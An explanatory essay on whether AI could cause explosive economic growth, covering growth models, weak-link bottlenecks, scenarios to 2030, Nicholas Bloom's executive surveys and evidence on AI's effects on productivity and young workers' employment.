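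Human researchers could not supply a 900-fold increase in research effort, but AI may be able to. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that pace, a 900-fold increase takes about three years. Spending can't rise 2.5-fold every year for long, but even a slower trend would allow a 900-fold increase within a decade. So for MacAskill and Moorhouse, ideas getting harder to find is less of a problem than the possibility that research needs things other than thinking, which wouldn't increase just because there were 900 times as many thinkers.

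### When machines also make the goods

So far AI has only done research. If machines could also produce everything else, growth could explode even with a high β. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Income per person then grows in the long run at the following rate:

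growth of technology ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

Capital's share of income rises as machines take over more tasks. If technology improves by 1% a year, income grows by 1.5% a year when capital earns a third of it, and by 10% a year when capital earns nine-tenths. At a share of 1, the formula has no finite answer. The shortage of people normally holds growth back, because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people.

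When every task is automated, output equals technology times the stock of machines, or A × K. If people invest a constant share s of output and machines don't wear out, the stock of machines grows at rate s × A. Any improvement in technology therefore permanently raises the growth rate. Research still gets harder, but machines do that work too, and there are more of them every year.

With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology in these equations eventually improves a quarter as fast as the stock of machines grows. If the stock of machines is growing by 20% a year and technology is improving by 5%, both rates double after about ten years, double again after five more, and again after another two and a half. A higher β delays this acceleration but doesn't prevent it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) states more generally that semi-endogenous models usually predict explosive growth once investment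 can increase the supply of labour as well as machines.

The assumption is very strong. Machines would have to mine the ore, build and repair the robots and run the power stations, with no shortage of land, energy or minerals. A chatbot that can do any office job would still be far from meeting it.

### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues themselves warn that a few tasks left to people could prevent the explosion. They draw on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap. Spending moves to whatever has not improved, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Software, for example, makes up about 2% of American GDP. If software and other goods are poor substitutes for each other, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about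 2% richer.

Charles I. Jones has since developed this argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing comparable tasks. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. But the tasks that people still do are weak links that limit the gains from automating the others, in research as well as in production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the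 vast majority of these weak links.

Jones and Tonetti's projections vary enormously with the speed of automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But the Bayesian Investor post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040 in their fastest scenario, where every kind of machine improves as computer chips have. The blogger expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

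This makes the two camps look closer than their headline claims. In these models, weak links delay explosive growth, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Davidson and colleagues (2026) built a model with bottlenecks in which explosive growth can still occur if automation is fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the others.

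### Scenarios to 2030

Jones also co-wrote the most detailed near-term projections. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, sets out three possible paths for the American economy without assigning probabilities to them.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP by 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher; AI adds less than half a point to yearly growth |
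| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher; yearly growth reaches 15% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Almost all of the extra growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply, and very little comes from faster research. Korinek and his co-authors use a ratio of λ to β of 1 to 2.86, taken from Bloom's paper. Research spending ends up about 32% higher than it would have been, which would eventually make technology about 10% better. Those gains take decades to build up, so technology is only 0.6% better by 2030.

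The small contribution from research depends heavily on how Korinek and colleagues built their model. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI increases research only as much as it increases the economy, and the model doesn't allow for setting a million AI researchers to work on one problem. New ideas make workers more productive but don't automate further tasks. Each scenario assumes a rate of AI improvement that already includes any speed-up from AI improving AI. Korinek and colleagues say that the model can't generate an explosion driven by research and that its estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Their extreme scenario still shows that growth could reach 15% a year, ten times the usual rate of technical progress, without ideas getting any easier to find.

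### How much research AI does now

The case for rapid automation has strengthened in the past year. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. AI's share of the code the company approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The best systems finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

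A simple calculation shows why AI doing 26% of the work has not yet transformed anything. Suppose every project needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, AI does its share instantly, and people spend the time they save on the remaining work. Researchers then finish about 1.35 times as many projects if AI does 26% of the work, twice as many at 50%, and ten times as many at 90%. Most of the acceleration comes from the last few tasks, as the weak-links argument implies, but a share that rises 25 points in five months could reach those tasks soon. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

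Mathematics is the closest we have to a test case for research that needs little besides thinking. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, many in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, so rising difficulty didn't stop AI there. MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted that progress would speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

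Evidence from the laboratory sciences is more mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, in which Hao and co-authors found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because productive scientists adopted AI sooner. The range of topics studied by AI users narrowed by nearly 5%, which fits a worry that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. The protein-structure program AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect, increasing basic research on proteins whose structure nobody had known before.

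In drug development, AI has sped up discovery most for moderately novel compounds and for companies with enough expertise to reject its false leads. A firm can generate candidate drugs many times faster than before but still have to test them in patients at the old speed.

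## What Bloom says about AI, productivity and work

Bloom now thinks there is about an even chance that AI will end the long slowdown in productivity growth. In his March 2026 talk at the San Francisco Fed, he called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* a historic paper and said, "That era may be over. I give it kind of 50/50." He wrote in his slides that a new survey of executives had led him to "significantly change" his views towards expecting more growth.

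His doubts come from the history of American labour productivity, which grew by 3% to 4% a year in the 1950s and now grows by about 1% to 1.5%. Computers, the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing all arrived during that decline, and none reversed it. AI looks different to Bloom, partly because firms have adopted it so quickly and partly because of what their executives expect from it. He also sees its effects at work, where his co-author Greg Thwaites used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to program a kind of economic model in about a week. Such models used to take a year or two. Bloom said that economists usually forecast from history and theory, and that it is less clear how useful this is when something is radically different.

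Bloom still thinks the paper's data are correct about the past, but he is less sure that the paper is "a perfect forecast going forward".

Bloom's 50/50 estimate is about productivity growth across the economy, whereas the paper measured how much research it takes to produce that growth. If firms spend the next few years learning to use software that already exists, output per worker will grow faster even though each further improvement still takes more research than the last. Bloom could therefore be right about growth even if research productivity keeps falling. None of the evidence he gave for changing his mind measures research productivity.

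Bloom was more reserved about AI's effect on research. He doubted that it would greatly increase his own output of papers, because the main constraint is time to think and because nobody can speed up the feedback economists get from presenting at seminars.

### How new technologies spread

Before the AI surveys, Bloom helped measure how long new technologies take to reach the rest of the economy. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2023) started with the full text of about three million patents awarded to American inventors. They picked out phrases that recurred in influential patents but had not existed before 1970. They then looked these up on Wikipedia and kept those whose pages described a technology, which removed phrases such as "climate change" and "performance metrics". This left 1,286 technologies. They searched for these in online job adverts from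 2010 to 2019 and found that about 51 million adverts mentioned at least one.

They used earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors, to find out which technologies mattered to business. They counted a technology as disruptive if it came up in at least 100 calls. Only 276 did, including cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning, but these accounted for about 77% of the adverts.

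Silicon Valley and the urban corridor of the north-eastern United States produced 56% of the disruptive technologies. Jobs involving a new technology start out clustered near where inventors developed it, and the clustering declines by only 18.5% in the first decade. At that pace the jobs would take more than 50 years to spread evenly across the country. This estimate is an extrapolation, since the job adverts cover a single decade, though they include technologies of very different ages. Kalyani and colleagues kept the 50-year estimate when they published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

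The jobs also change as they spread. When a technology first takes off, 57% of the job adverts that mention it ask for a college degree, at a time when about 30% of Americans had one. Thirty years later the share is still about 50%. Less skilled jobs, which mostly involve using the technology, move away from its birthplace fairly quickly. Research, development and production jobs stay nearby, and those places keep an outsized share of the skilled jobs for about four decades.

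Kalyani and colleagues point out that a job advert shows an opening, which the employer may never fill, and that adverts contain no information about the jobs a technology destroys. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once everybody uses it.

In the San Francisco talk, Bloom argued that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. He showed a chart, supplied by Kalyani, in which the share of job adverts mentioning AI rose faster than for almost any other technology. He also said that cloud computing had reached about half of firms after ten years and AI about three-quarters after three. The cloud figure came from someone he sat opposite at a company event, so it is weak evidence. His explanation for the speed is more persuasive. He said that more people use AI outside their jobs than in them, so they arrive at work already knowing how to use it. In 1994, by contrast, he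 shared a computer at work and had none at home, as was normal for an expensive new technology.

Fast adoption is compatible with the 50-year figure because the diffusion study measures where the jobs are, while Bloom's comparison is mostly about how many firms use the technology. Nearly every firm in the country could use a chatbot even if the people who build chatbots stayed in San Francisco.

Bloom also says that firms can use a technology without gaining much from it, as happened with the electric motor. Steam-powered factories were tall and thin because belts carried power from one central shaft. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a single electric motor and gained little. The benefits took 20 or 30 years to appear, after firms had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. He gave a more recent example from Stanford, where he chairs admissions to the economics PhD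 program. He said AI would be well suited to reading 700 applications and thousands of reference letters, but the university forbids it for fear of a story in the *New York Times*.

Bloom expects obstacles like these, more than the technology, to determine what happens over the next two or three years. Other economists have since reached a similar view. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists described AI use to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve as "wide but shallow". In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that American workers used generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used it.

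### What executives report and expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Bloom noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10% to 20% a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects about half a percent in total over ten years. Bloom responded by asking the people who have to make AI work in ordinary companies.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which Bloom wrote with twelve others, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers added questions to existing business surveys, three of them run by central banks, including a British panel that Bloom helped to found in 2016. In the American and British surveys, recruiters telephone each firm to confirm they have the right person, usually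 the finance director or chief executive, and no respondent is paid. Bloom considers this essential because AI programs posing as executives now overrun online surveys that pay.

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms use AI, ranging from 78% in the United States to 59% in Australia. The US Census Bureau's figure is only about 18%. Bloom suspects that junior employees fill in the Census forms and don't know what the rest of the company is doing. The two surveys also measure AI use differently. Yotzov and colleagues list robotics and self-driving vehicles among the kinds of AI a firm might use, and in three of the four countries they give more weight to firms with more employees. Weighting by employment nearly doubled the Census figure in early 2024, from 5% to 9%.

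Bloom puts more trust in the executives' answers to a simpler question about how much they use AI themselves. They averaged 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

Over the previous three years, more than 90% of firms in the survey reported that AI had no effect on the number of people they employed, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity. The average productivity gain over the three years was 0.29%, and the average effect on jobs was about zero. The Census Bureau counted far fewer AI users but found a similar result for jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of businesses in its survey of late 2025 and early 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and that the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

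The same executives expected the next three years to be different. Yotzov and colleagues also put the questions to about 3,000 American workers, whose answers about jobs went the other way:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Sales per employee | Jobs at their firm |
|---|---|---|
| US executives | +2.25% | −1.2% |
| UK executives | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Executives, four-country average | +1.4% | −0.7% |
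| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Bloom called the American productivity forecast enormous and said in his slides that it would roughly double productivity growth, which overstates the effect. A gain of 2.25% over three years is 0.75 points a year, which would make growth 50% to 75% faster than his own baseline of 1% to 1.5%. The four-country average adds less than half a point a year. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, gives a similar figure from the International Monetary Fund, a possible boost to global growth of about half a point a year over the next decade.

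The survey's summer 2026 round added Canada, Mexico and South Africa and reached nearly 9,000 executives. The share of firms using AI had risen to 78%, and executives' own use to 2.1 hours a week, though the change of countries makes the comparison inexact. American firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, or around $300 billion in total. More than half of the spending came from 2% of firms, so the typical firm is still spending very little.

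### How far to trust the forecasts

Executives in the American and British panels also forecast their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. Yotzov and colleagues compared those forecasts with what happened and describe the match as tight. In one of the panels, though, firms that expected sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than others' saw them grow only about 5 points faster. The forecasts are still useful, but they look only one year ahead and cover things executives deal with constantly. It is much harder to forecast what a new technology will do over three years.

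The way the survey collects answers matters more. Executives chose from five options, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every answer in the top category as 7.5%. Only 12% of executives chose it for productivity, but they supply well over half of the average gain. An executive who expected productivity to rise by 50% would have counted the same as one who expected 6%. Even if every executive had ticked the top box, the average would have come out at about 2.5% a year. The survey therefore can't test predictions like Amodei's, because it had no way to record them. (It does show that they are not what most executives expect, since 60% foresaw no effect on productivity at all.)

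Yotzov and colleagues also weight each country in the four-country averages by its number of responses, so the United States counts for about a sixth of the total and Germany, where executives expected much smaller effects, for roughly two-fifths. The American figures are therefore a better guide to the American economy than the averages.

Bloom said of the survey, "I don't think our data's hugely reliable", but he struggled to think of a better source. Executives' individual mistakes will tend to cancel out, but they could all be too optimistic, or a recession could upset every forecast at once. Executives give numbers but aren't asked how their firms mean to achieve them, because they will spend only about five minutes on the survey. It also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and so misses most start-ups. Bloom thinks this matters little over three years, since larger firms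 have about 95% of employment, but it could matter a great deal over ten, given that a company like Anthropic had no revenue until March 2023.

Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI has so far had no measurable link to productivity, though gains might still come later, as they did with electric motors. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), firms increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity improvements to investors, but its effect isn't clear in national figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, attributes the recent pickup in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

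Bloom leans towards the executives' view, though employees might seem better placed to judge because they do the work. A friend told him that at one company the marketing staff thought AI would make their jobs easier, while the board was wondering whether it needed a marketing department. This is a reasonable argument about jobs, since executives make those decisions, but it's less convincing about productivity, since employees are the first to run into the obstacles Bloom himself emphasises.

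Bloom limited his forecasts to three years and said he would rather ask technologists for a ten-year view. He expects the subject of AI to get more complicated once it becomes caught up in party politics. He did not discuss AI safety or catastrophic risk in the talk.

### Jobs and young workers

Bloom does not expect AI to cause a large overall loss of jobs within three years. The executives' forecast of 1.2% fewer jobs comes to about two million when applied to the whole American labour market. (Yotzov and colleagues give 1.75 million for all four countries together, which looks inconsistent. They appear to have applied the 0.7% average, in which the United States has little weight.) Bloom was not very worried about two million, first because the survey covers only existing firms, which tend to shed jobs over time while new firms create them. Second, about five million Americans leave or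 lose a job every month, so two million over three years is roughly 1% of normal turnover.

The first reason is a good one, although nobody knows how many jobs new firms will create. The second compares unlike things, because most people who leave a job each month are replaced or move to another one, whereas the two million is a net reduction. If nothing offset it, more than 1% of workers would be without jobs they would otherwise have had, which would be a noticeable rise in unemployment but far short of a collapse.

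Later evidence supports Bloom's account of the past three years. Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that AI had had no apparent impact on the job market, and Carollo and colleagues call the effects small and somewhat mixed. But particular groups can suffer large losses even when the overall effect is small. Central Banking reports a warning to Warsh that white-collar workers may face a "China shock", a reference to the American factory towns that lost their main employers to Chinese imports while national employment held up.

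Young people are the most likely to lose out. Yotzov and colleagues asked a small group of British firms that planned to cut staff how they would do it. The firms planned to make about two-thirds of the reduction by hiring fewer people, which spares existing workers but leaves fewer openings for those looking for a first job.

Bloom doubts that AI has weakened graduate hiring yet. Studies that attribute weak graduate hiring to AI usually compare the periods before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Interest rates were also rising sharply around then, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. He thinks interest rates are the more likely cause, and said that Google's chief economist had reached the same conclusion.

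The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bloom's colleague at Stanford, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using payroll records, they estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16% relative to others. Their method removed the effect of shocks to a whole firm, such as higher interest rates making it hire less across the board. Rates could still explain some of the gap if they led companies to cut junior programmers more than other junior staff. In August 2026 the same three economists found no widespread displacement, but put employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers.

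Bloom's survey can't settle this, because its questions are about a firm's total workforce. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of a company's staff, a 16% fall in their number would cut the total by about 0.3%, and an executive could honestly report no effect. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have better evidence on this narrower question, so Bloom's view that AI has had little to do with weak hiring of the young now looks doubtful, even if he is right about employment as a whole.

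Bloom expects AI to affect jobs more from now on, but he isn't sure whether that will be bad for graduates. A friend who is a partner in a law firm told him that the firm hires fewer new associates because AI can do the basic casework and prepare the slides. But IBM and Cloudflare have said they will take on more interns and entry-level staff, because young people already know how to use AI.
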